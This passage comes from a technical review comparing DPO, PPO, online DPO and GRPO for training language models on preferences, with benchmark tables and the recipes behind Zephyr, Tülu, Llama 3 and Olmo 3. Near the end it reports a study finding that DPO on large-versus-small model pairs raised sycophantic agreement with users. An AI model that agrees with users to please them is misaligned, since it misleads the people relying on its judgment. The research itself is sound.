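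- **Samples from the current policy are more useful.** They object that this does not identify a mechanism, because the labels on those samples come from a reward model trained on the old data.
- **Offline DPO fails to stay near the reference model.** This probably contributes, but both versions used the same form of regularisation, and adding a KL penalty to DPO did not close the gap in earlier work such as HyPO.
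- **Extra samples make optimisation easier.** Nearly tripling the number of prompts for online training barely improved the win rate.
- **Reward models make better use of varied data.** The online procedure still improved an offline DPO model when all the training pairs came from a single model.

They also compared three reward models trained on the same comparisons: one that scored the whole response, one that used the sum of the policy's token log-probabilities, and DPO's implicit reward. Accuracy on held-out comparisons was highest for the first and lowest for the third. As the number of candidates grew, the quality of the summaries that each model picked followed the same order. Better generalisation to new responses may therefore be part of the explanation, but it doesn't explain why the whole-response model was already better on familiar ones.

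Swamy and colleagues propose that judging a summary is simpler than writing one. If training tends to find simple functions first, the reward model will learn a simple rule from limited data. Reinforcement learning then needs to search only the policies that are best for some simple rule, while offline DPO searches all policies. They prove that, under certain conditions, training a reward model and then applying reinforcement learning is equivalent to maximum likelihood over that smaller set. The reward model adds an assumption that preferences follow a simple rule, but no information about the preferences themselves.

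In support, they found that a reward model much smaller than the policy picked summaries almost as well as one the same size as the policy. They also predicted that online training would lose its advantage if judging were no easier than writing. Online training gained only about 1 point over offline DPO with two-word summaries, and nothing when the reward was based on word overlap with a human-written summary.

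These tests do not isolate the cause. There are far fewer possible two-word summaries than long ones, so a fixed number of comparisons covers a larger share of them, and a coverage-based theory would also predict a smaller gap. In the overlap test, the reward depends on a human summary that the reward model is not given for a new post. The model's scores may have been poor, which would remove the advantage under almost any theory. Swamy and colleagues claim only that they found less evidence against their hypothesis than against the others. Reducing the amount of preference data left the gap roughly constant, which fits their hypothesis but also fits others.

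### How implicit rewards generalise

Lin and colleagues (2024) found that DPO's implicit reward was less accurate than a separate reward model on data unlike the training set. The two differ in two ways, because the implicit reward is a sum over tokens and also includes the reference model. Swamy and colleagues tested these differences separately and found that each reduced accuracy, even on data like the training set.

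In 2025, Razin and colleagues found more mixed results, described in the section on DPO. Implicit rewards usually did worse on reworded responses, but not on mathematics and code. A single accuracy figure for unfamiliar data can therefore hide opposite results for changes in wording and changes in subject.

The two groups also disagree about the cause. Swamy and colleagues argue that learning an implicit reward is as hard as learning to generate, because a policy's token values already determine what it writes. Razin and colleagues' experiment with Hamiltonian cycles is evidence against this, because their model learned to rank routes without learning to generate them. Ranking requires only that correct responses have higher implicit rewards than incorrect ones, a much weaker requirement than matching the true reward everywhere.

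The results on mathematics support the same conclusion. Checking a solution is often easier than finding one, so implicit rewards should do especially badly on mathematics if the difficulty of generation were the main problem, but they don't. Razin and colleagues' explanation, that implicit rewards depend too much on specific tokens, better fits their results on paraphrases and translations. Their findings don't rule out the argument about simple rules for summarisation, where Swamy and colleagues tested it.

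## Comparisons with reinforcement learning and use in released models, 2023 to 2026

DPO came out in May 2023, but Lambert recalls that it took people until about that autumn to find data and settings that worked. The main discovery was that DPO needed a surprisingly low learning rate, the setting that controls how far each update moves the model's parameters.

### Zephyr and the learning rate

DPO began to spread with Zephyr-7B, which a team at Hugging Face released in October 2023. Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023, *Zephyr*) first fine-tuned the pretrained model Mistral 7B on about 200,000 dialogues written by GPT-3.5. They then trained it with DPO on UltraFeedback, a data set of 64,000 prompts, each with four responses scored by GPT-4. For each prompt, they used the highest-scoring response as the preferred output and one of the other three, chosen at random, as the dispreferred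 output. No people labelled the pairs. A training run typically took two to four hours on 16 GPUs.

Tunstall and colleagues used a peak learning rate of 5 × 10^−7 for DPO, one fortieth of their rate for supervised fine-tuning, and did not report testing other rates. In *Camels in a Changing Climate*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2023) called this low rate necessary for stable and effective training. In 2024, much the same group tried rates ten times higher and lower, and 5 × 10^−7 worked best.

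A likely reason is that small changes add up over a long response. With β = 0.1, a predicted preference of 0.9 requires the widening of 22 calculated earlier. If both responses have 200 tokens, that is an average change of only 0.055 per token. A large step can easily overshoot this, and the DPO loss does not pull the policy back.

The best learning rate depends on the model. *OLMo* (2024) reused Zephyr's rate of 5 × 10^−7. *Tulu 3* (2024) used the same rate for a model with 8 billion parameters but lowered it to 2 × 10^−7 for one with 70 billion. In *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the best of five rates was 2 × 10^−6, four times Zephyr's.

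Tunstall and colleagues also tested which stages of training mattered. MT-Bench is a set of conversations that GPT-4 rates from 1 to 10, and AlpacaEval measures the share of responses that GPT-4 prefers to those of an older OpenAI model.

| Training | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 6.64 | 85.7% |
| The same, then more fine-tuning on the preferred responses | 6.19 | 78.5% |
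| Supervised fine-tuning, then DPO | 7.00 | 86.1% |
| DPO only | 4.76 | 30.8% |

The model trained only with DPO did not learn the chat format and kept printing the markers that separate turns. Training the fine-tuned model to imitate the preferred responses made it worse, while training it to contrast them with the dispreferred ones improved its MT-Bench score. The paper describes a large gain on both benchmarks, but the AlpacaEval gain of 0.4 points is well within the standard error of 1.2.

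These runs used one pass through the preference data. After one pass, the model ordered the training pairs almost perfectly, which is normally a sign of overfitting. Two more passes still improved the chat scores, and the final model scored 7.34 on MT-Bench, compared with 6.86 for Meta's Llama-2-Chat, which is ten times as large. However, GPT-4 both labelled the preference data and judged the answers, and Tunstall and colleagues warn that it favours models trained on its own output.

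### Tülu 2 and Llama 3

Ivison and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI applied Zephyr's settings to Tülu 2, a family of models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. Training was stable at all three sizes and took about seven days for the largest model. That model's AlpacaEval win rate rose from 86.6% to 95.1%, while its general knowledge score barely changed.

After DPO, the largest model's score on TydiQA, a test of question answering in many languages, fell from 53.6 to 35.8, and the 13-billion-parameter model's score fell by 13.5 points. These results contradict Ivison and colleagues' summary that DPO improves open-ended writing without degrading capabilities. Averaged over all the benchmarks, DPO raised the smallest model's score by 1.6 points and lowered the largest model's by 1.7.

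Lambert lists Llama 3 Instruct among the prominent models that used DPO. Meta's 2024 report on Llama 3 describes two changes to the loss. The researchers left formatting tokens, such as the marker that ends a response, out of the log-probabilities because they had seen models repeat themselves or stop abruptly. These tokens occur in both responses, so the loss would raise their probability in one and lower it in the other. The researchers also added a supervised loss on the preferred response, with a weight of 0.2, to keep its probability from falling. Pang and colleagues had used a similar term earlier in 2024.

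### PPO against DPO

In early 2024, DPO often did best on academic benchmarks, although the best-known commercial chatbots had used PPO. Xu and colleagues, whose theoretical argument is in the previous section, asked whether better settings for PPO would change the academic results. They trained the 34-billion-parameter Code Llama on APPS, a collection of programming problems. The table shows how many introductory problems each model solved in at least one of five attempts.

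| Training | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 38.6% |
| Iterative DPO | 34.2% |
| PPO, basic version | 18.0% |
| PPO with rewards normalised relative to the baseline | 38.1% |
| The same, with larger batches | 42.3% |
| The same, with a reference model that slowly follows the policy | 44.4% |

PPO did much worse than DPO in its basic version and much better once tuned, so which algorithm wins a comparison can depend on how much effort went into each. Model size also mattered, since a model with 7 billion parameters solved slightly fewer introductory problems even with tuned PPO than with supervised fine-tuning.

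On CodeContest, a harder set of programming problems, the model solved 15.2% of the test problems before preference training when it could submit ten programs chosen from 1,000 samples. PPO raised this to 22.4%. After one pass of DPO on stored correct and incorrect programs, the model solved none and often wrote meaningless code. The drop to zero looks more like a failed run than a fair measure of what DPO can do. PPO also learned from different information from DPO, because it could run tests on new programs throughout training.

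Differences in dialogue were smaller. Xu and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B on Anthropic's dialogue data. GPT-4 rated PPO's responses better in 42% of comparisons and DPO's in 30%, and the rest were ties. They also tried an iterative version of DPO, in which the policy generates new responses and a reward model labels them. PPO won 36% of comparisons against this version and lost 28%.

On a safety data set, DPO's results depended heavily on the starting model and the choice of pairs:

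| Training of Llama-2-7B | Safe responses |
|---|---|
| DPO from a general instruction-following model | 55.4% |
| DPO after fine-tuning on safe responses from the same data set | 71.8% |
| The same, without pairs of two unsafe responses | 80.8% |
| The same, also without pairs of two safe responses | 95.8% |
| Iterative DPO, four rounds | 99.9% |
| PPO from the general model | 99.5% |

The gain from removing pairs whose two responses are of the same type resembles the result of Razin and colleagues' refusal experiment. However, removing pairs of two safe responses made the model less helpful, because those pairs carried the information about helpfulness. Iterative DPO matched PPO on safety but was still clearly less helpful.

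Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, ran a more controlled comparison with the 13-billion-parameter Tülu 2. For each of five data sets, they used the same labelled pairs and the same starting model for DPO and PPO, and they tuned the settings of both methods in pilot experiments. Scores are averages over six categories of benchmarks, and the starting model scored 56.8.

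| Preference data | DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| StackExchange votes | 56.7 | 57.3 |
| Chatbot Arena (2023) | 54.7 | 55.9 |
| Anthropic dialogue | 57.8 | 57.9 |
| Nectar | 58.4 | 58.7 |
| UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 62.2 |

PPO scored higher than DPO on every data set used to compare them, by a statistically significant average of 0.7 points. The choice of data mattered far more. The model's average score after DPO ranged from 51.5 to 61.0 across 14 data sets, and bad data left it worse than before DPO.

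On average, PPO scored 2.9 points higher than DPO in coding, 2.3 in safety and 1.3 in reasoning, while DPO scored 2.5 points higher in truthfulness. The safety advantage came entirely from the Chatbot Arena data set, whose volunteers seem to prefer more toxic responses. Models trained on those preferences scored 67.3 on safety with DPO and 79.4 with PPO. DPO was slightly safer on three of the other four data sets. In reasoning, PPO-trained models were much more likely to write out intermediate steps, which may explain part of their advantage.

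Replacing the 13-billion-parameter reward model with one of 70 billion parameters greatly improved the selection of the best of 16 responses, but raised the PPO-trained policy's average score only from 62.2 to 62.8. Most of that gain came from a school mathematics benchmark, where accuracy rose from 53% to 58%. When PPO used unlabelled prompts from the benchmark's training set, accuracy on that benchmark reached 62%. Offline DPO cannot use such prompts because it needs labelled responses.

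With Llama 3 as the base model, DPO averaged 64.1 and PPO between 64.9 and 65.8, depending on the size of the reward model. A sentence in the paper reverses this order, but PPO's published scores are higher. Ivison and colleagues matched the labelled data but did not match or measure compute. Sampling responses took more than 95% of PPO's training time, and DPO skips that step, so these results do not show which method performs better with the same compute.

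### Online against offline training

PPO differs from DPO in both its loss and its use of responses generated during training. To isolate the second difference, *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) used IPO's squared loss for both online and offline training. Its results therefore concern the source of the responses, not cross-entropy.

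Tang and colleagues first trained a preference model with 11 billion parameters on human comparisons, treated its judgments as the truth, and used it to relabel the data. They trained the offline policy directly on the relabelled pairs, and the online policy on its own new responses, labelled by a smaller preference model trained on the same pairs. Both policies had 770 million parameters. They tuned the offline runs and mostly left the online runs at default settings, which should have favoured offline training.

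At equal KL divergence from the starting model, online training generally gave better responses than offline training on all four tasks, and its best results were also higher. The gap was largest for summarisation and helpfulness. The researchers then tested five explanations for the gap.

One possible explanation was that online training covers a wider range of responses. To test this, the researchers saved every pair from an online run and trained a new policy on them. Training on the pairs in their original order reproduces the online run exactly. Training on them in random order was hardly better than training on the ordinary offline data, except on the Chatbot Arena task. Slight shuffling did no harm, so the responses only have to be reasonably close to what the policy currently generates.

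Tang and colleagues also replaced the offline data with pairs written by the final online policy, which was much better than the starting model. Offline training on these pairs produced only a slight improvement and did not close the gap with online training. Accuracy in judging pairs did not explain the gap either, because the offline policies classified pairs better than the online policies did but wrote worse responses.

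To test whether the contrast between winner and loser caused the gap, Tang and colleagues used supervised training on the winning response alone. The gap remained on most tasks, but shuffled online data now closed it. With policies of up to 11 billion parameters, the gap narrowed but did not disappear, and on two of three tasks the shuffled data again came much closer to the online result. They present this work as evidence against the coverage explanation, but these two experiments suggest that coverage matters more for larger models and other losses.

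Taking at least one response in each pair from the starting model improved offline training the most. These pairs resemble the first batches of an online run.

None of the three comparisons from 2024 gave the methods equal compute. Ivison and colleagues held the labelled data equal. Tang and colleagues did too, but measured budget by KL divergence rather than compute. Xu and colleagues' programming tests equalised neither labelled data nor compute. Swamy and colleagues' 2025 comparison equalised gradient steps, but not the compute used to generate and score new summaries.

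### Online DPO and GRPO

Online DPO keeps the cross-entropy loss but forms each pair from responses the policy has just generated, using scores from a reward model or an answer checker to pick a better and a worse one. In semi-online DPO, the responses come from a copy of the policy that receives the latest parameters only every s updates. Training is online when s is 1 and offline when the copy is never updated.

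The main reinforcement learning alternative by 2025 was GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), which Feng and colleagues also used. It samples a group of responses to the same prompt and subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward to get that response's advantage. The average replaces the baseline that PPO gets from a value model. If one of four answers is correct and receives a reward of 1, while the others receive 0, the average is 0.25. The correct answer then has an advantage of 0.75 and the others have −0.25. The original version of GRPO also divides these by the group's standard deviation, which gives 1.73 and −0.58.

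*Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared all these methods on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. For mathematics, a program checked the final answers, and DPO paired a random correct response with a random incorrect one. For general instructions, a reward model scored the responses, and DPO paired the highest-scoring one with the lowest-scoring one. The benchmark scores below are percentages. A version of GPT-4 judged the responses for AlpacaEval 2, and GPT-4o judged them for Arena-Hard.

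| Training | Math500 | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 47.4 | 27.3 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 53.2 | 38.2 |
| Semi-online DPO, s = 10 | 57.2 | 81.6 | 43.0 |
| Online DPO | 58.7 | 83.1 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 58.1 | 75.2 | 54.3 |

Moving from offline to online DPO, which uses fresher responses, added 5.0, 29.9 and 12.2 points on the three benchmarks. Switching from online DPO to GRPO, which uses a different loss, changed the scores by −0.6, −7.9 and +3.9 points. Fresher responses therefore had a larger effect than the change of loss on every benchmark, and neither loss was better on all three.

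The offline run did worse because its data became outdated as the policy changed. Training on another model's text was not the cause, since the responses came from the starting model itself and were scored in the same way. Somewhat outdated data still worked in mathematics, where semi-online DPO with s = 100 scored 58.9, as good as full online training. Updating the generating model less often also makes training more efficient, because many machines can generate responses in parallel without waiting for each update.

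These results also qualify Xu and colleagues' conclusion that DPO fails on difficult tasks with checkable answers. At least in mathematics, the cross-entropy loss did as well as GRPO when the pairs were fresh. However, the evidence comes from one 8-billion-parameter model, and Lanchantin and colleagues updated DPO's reference model during some runs but not in others.

### How closely GRPO resembles DPO

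In experiments from the 2025 paper *It Takes Two: Your GRPO Is Secretly DPO*, GRPO with two responses per prompt matched or beat GRPO with 16 on most reasoning benchmarks, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026). The proposed explanation is that GRPO works by contrasting good and bad responses, as DPO does, and that large groups mostly add redundant pairs.

The algebra supports part of this. Suppose a group of K responses contains m correct and n incorrect ones, with rewards of 1 and 0. The average reward is m/K, and the standard deviation is √(mn)/K. Each correct response then has an advantage of √(n/m) and each incorrect one −√(m/n). Averaging the policy gradient over the group gives

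GRPO update: ( √(mn) / K ) × ( average of ∇log π over correct responses − average of ∇log π over incorrect responses )

The DPO update for one pair, derived earlier, is also the gradient for the better response minus the gradient for the worse one, multiplied by β σ(−u), where u is the margin.

*Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning* (2026) uses this result to call the methods equivalent up to a positive weight when rewards are binary and PPO's clipping is omitted. *When Right Meets Wrong* (2026) derives a similar contrast with the clipping included.

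DPO's weight shrinks as the policy's implicit reward separates the preferred output from the dispreferred one, whereas GRPO's weight depends only on how many responses in the group were correct. With one correct and one incorrect response, GRPO's weight is always 1/2, however far the policy has moved from the reference model.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* writes the two-response GRPO loss in the form of DPO's, with the policy that generated the responses as the reference model. For fresh responses, that policy is identical to the current one, so both log-ratios are zero and σ(−u) is exactly 1/2 for every pair. The logistic function therefore gives every pair the same weight in the first update. Calling GRPO "secretly DPO" overstates the resemblance, because GRPO shares DPO's direction for a given pair but lacks the weighting that comes from cross-entropy and DPO's ability to learn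 from stored responses.

The advice to use two responses also has a limit. When all responses in a group are correct or all are incorrect, mn is zero and the group contributes nothing. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) concludes that the right group size depends on the difficulty of the prompt. If a response is correct with probability p, the chance of a mixed group is 1 − p^K − (1 − p)^K:

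| Probability of a correct response | Mixed group, K = 2 | Mixed group, K = 16 | Expected mixed pairs from 16 responses to eight prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 4.0 |
| 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.56 | 0.76 |
| 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.15 | 0.16 |

A model rarely learns anything from two responses to a hard prompt. But sampling two responses for each of eight equally hard prompts yields, on average, at least as many mixed groups as sampling 16 responses for a single prompt. Small groups can therefore work well when there are plenty of prompts, while larger groups are better for learning from a few difficult ones.

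### Strong and weak models as sources of pairs

Developers of open models in 2024 and 2025 commonly used DPO after supervised fine-tuning and before reinforcement learning. The Allen Institute for AI trained Tülu 3, released in November 2024, with supervised fine-tuning, then DPO, then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which the reward comes from a check such as whether a mathematical answer is right. The DPO stage took 10 hours on 8 GPUs for the 8-billion-parameter model and 19 hours on 64 GPUs for the 70-billion-parameter model.

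Developers changed how they made the pairs. Lambert, who worked on Tülu 3, explains that its data mixed responses from many models with some from the model in training, to target the text that this model would write. Tang and colleagues had found the same kind of pair useful. In 2025, the Olmo 3 team, from the same institute, and Hugging Face's SmolLM3 team instead used Qwen3 32B for preferred responses and Qwen3 0.6B, which is about fifty times smaller, for dispreferred ones. Lambert says the two teams arrived at this pairing independently.

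Delta learning is the idea that the difference between the two responses in a pair matters more than the quality of either one. For example, suppose a model writes responses of quality 6, and a pair contains responses of quality 5 and 2. Imitating the better response would pull the model down towards 5. DPO instead strengthens whatever distinguishes the 5 from the 2, such as more careful checking of each step. If the same habit also distinguishes an 8 from a 6, the model can improve even though both examples are worse than its own responses.

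*Olmo 3* (2025) provides direct evidence for the value of the contrast between preferred and dispreferred responses. Further supervised fine-tuning on the preferred responses alone lowered the scores on every benchmark, while DPO on the full pairs improved the model. Tunstall and colleagues' Zephyr test had shown the same pattern on a smaller scale. Ivison and colleagues' experiment with UltraFeedback is also consistent with this. They built three sets of pairs from the dataset's strongest, middling and weakest models, and DPO on these sets led to average scores of 57.3, 58.1 and 57.5, so the strength of the models that wrote the responses made little difference.

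The Olmo 3 team also tested whether the DPO stage was still useful when reinforcement learning followed. They ran 1,000 steps of RLVR on a 7-billion-parameter model, starting from either the supervised model or the DPO model. Both improved, but the DPO model was consistently the better starting point, and all three stages together gave the best overall performance. On some tasks that reinforcement learning targeted directly, such as the mathematics competition AIME 2025, the supervised model nearly caught up with the DPO model. A longer reinforcement learning run might narrow the difference further.

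Training on pairs of this kind can also produce unwanted behavior, because a large and a small model differ in many ways besides accuracy. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) measured how often 7-billion-parameter versions of Olmo 3 went along with a user's opinion. The rate more than doubled after the DPO stage and stayed high through RLVR. The DPO stage included 125,000 pairs made with the large and small Qwen models and another 125,000 judged by a GPT model. Training only on the judged pairs led to less sycophantic agreement than training only on the large-and-small pairs. Because the loss rewards any difference that predicts the label, a developer can increase sycophancy unintentionally, even if none of the pairs are about it.

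### Recipes in 2026

DPO was still a standard stage in published recipes in late 2026. *WildTrace* (2026), an October paper on detecting training data, describes the three typical components of post-training as supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning, such as GRPO. Lambert writes that leading models still use DPO and its relatives extensively because they are simple. He considers reinforcement learning slightly better, but recommends that most practitioners start with these methods because DPO lets a team test changes to its data quickly, and data often matter more than the algorithm.

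Lambert also expects reasoning models to make DPO less attractive relative to reinforcement learning. Developers train these models mainly with reinforcement learning, so they already have the software and hardware to generate and score responses on a large scale. Once a team has this infrastructure, DPO's simplicity is less of an advantage.

Another alternative is on-policy distillation, in which the model in training writes a response and a stronger teacher model supplies target probabilities for each token. This feedback is much more detailed than a preference pair, which gives one bit of information about two whole responses. Developers can also use several teachers, each specialized in one area, to combine their skills in a single model. *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) cites many methods of this kind, as well as a report on NVIDIA's Nemotron-Cascade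 2 whose title mentions a sequence of reinforcement learning stages and on-policy distillation across multiple domains.

A developer that uses reinforcement learning or distillation can still use DPO, since one training recipe can include all three. Olmo 3 combines DPO with reinforcement learning, and a distillation stage could come before or after either one. Developers have not published complete recipes for the strongest closed models, so it is unknown whether those recipes include binary cross-entropy on preference pairs.
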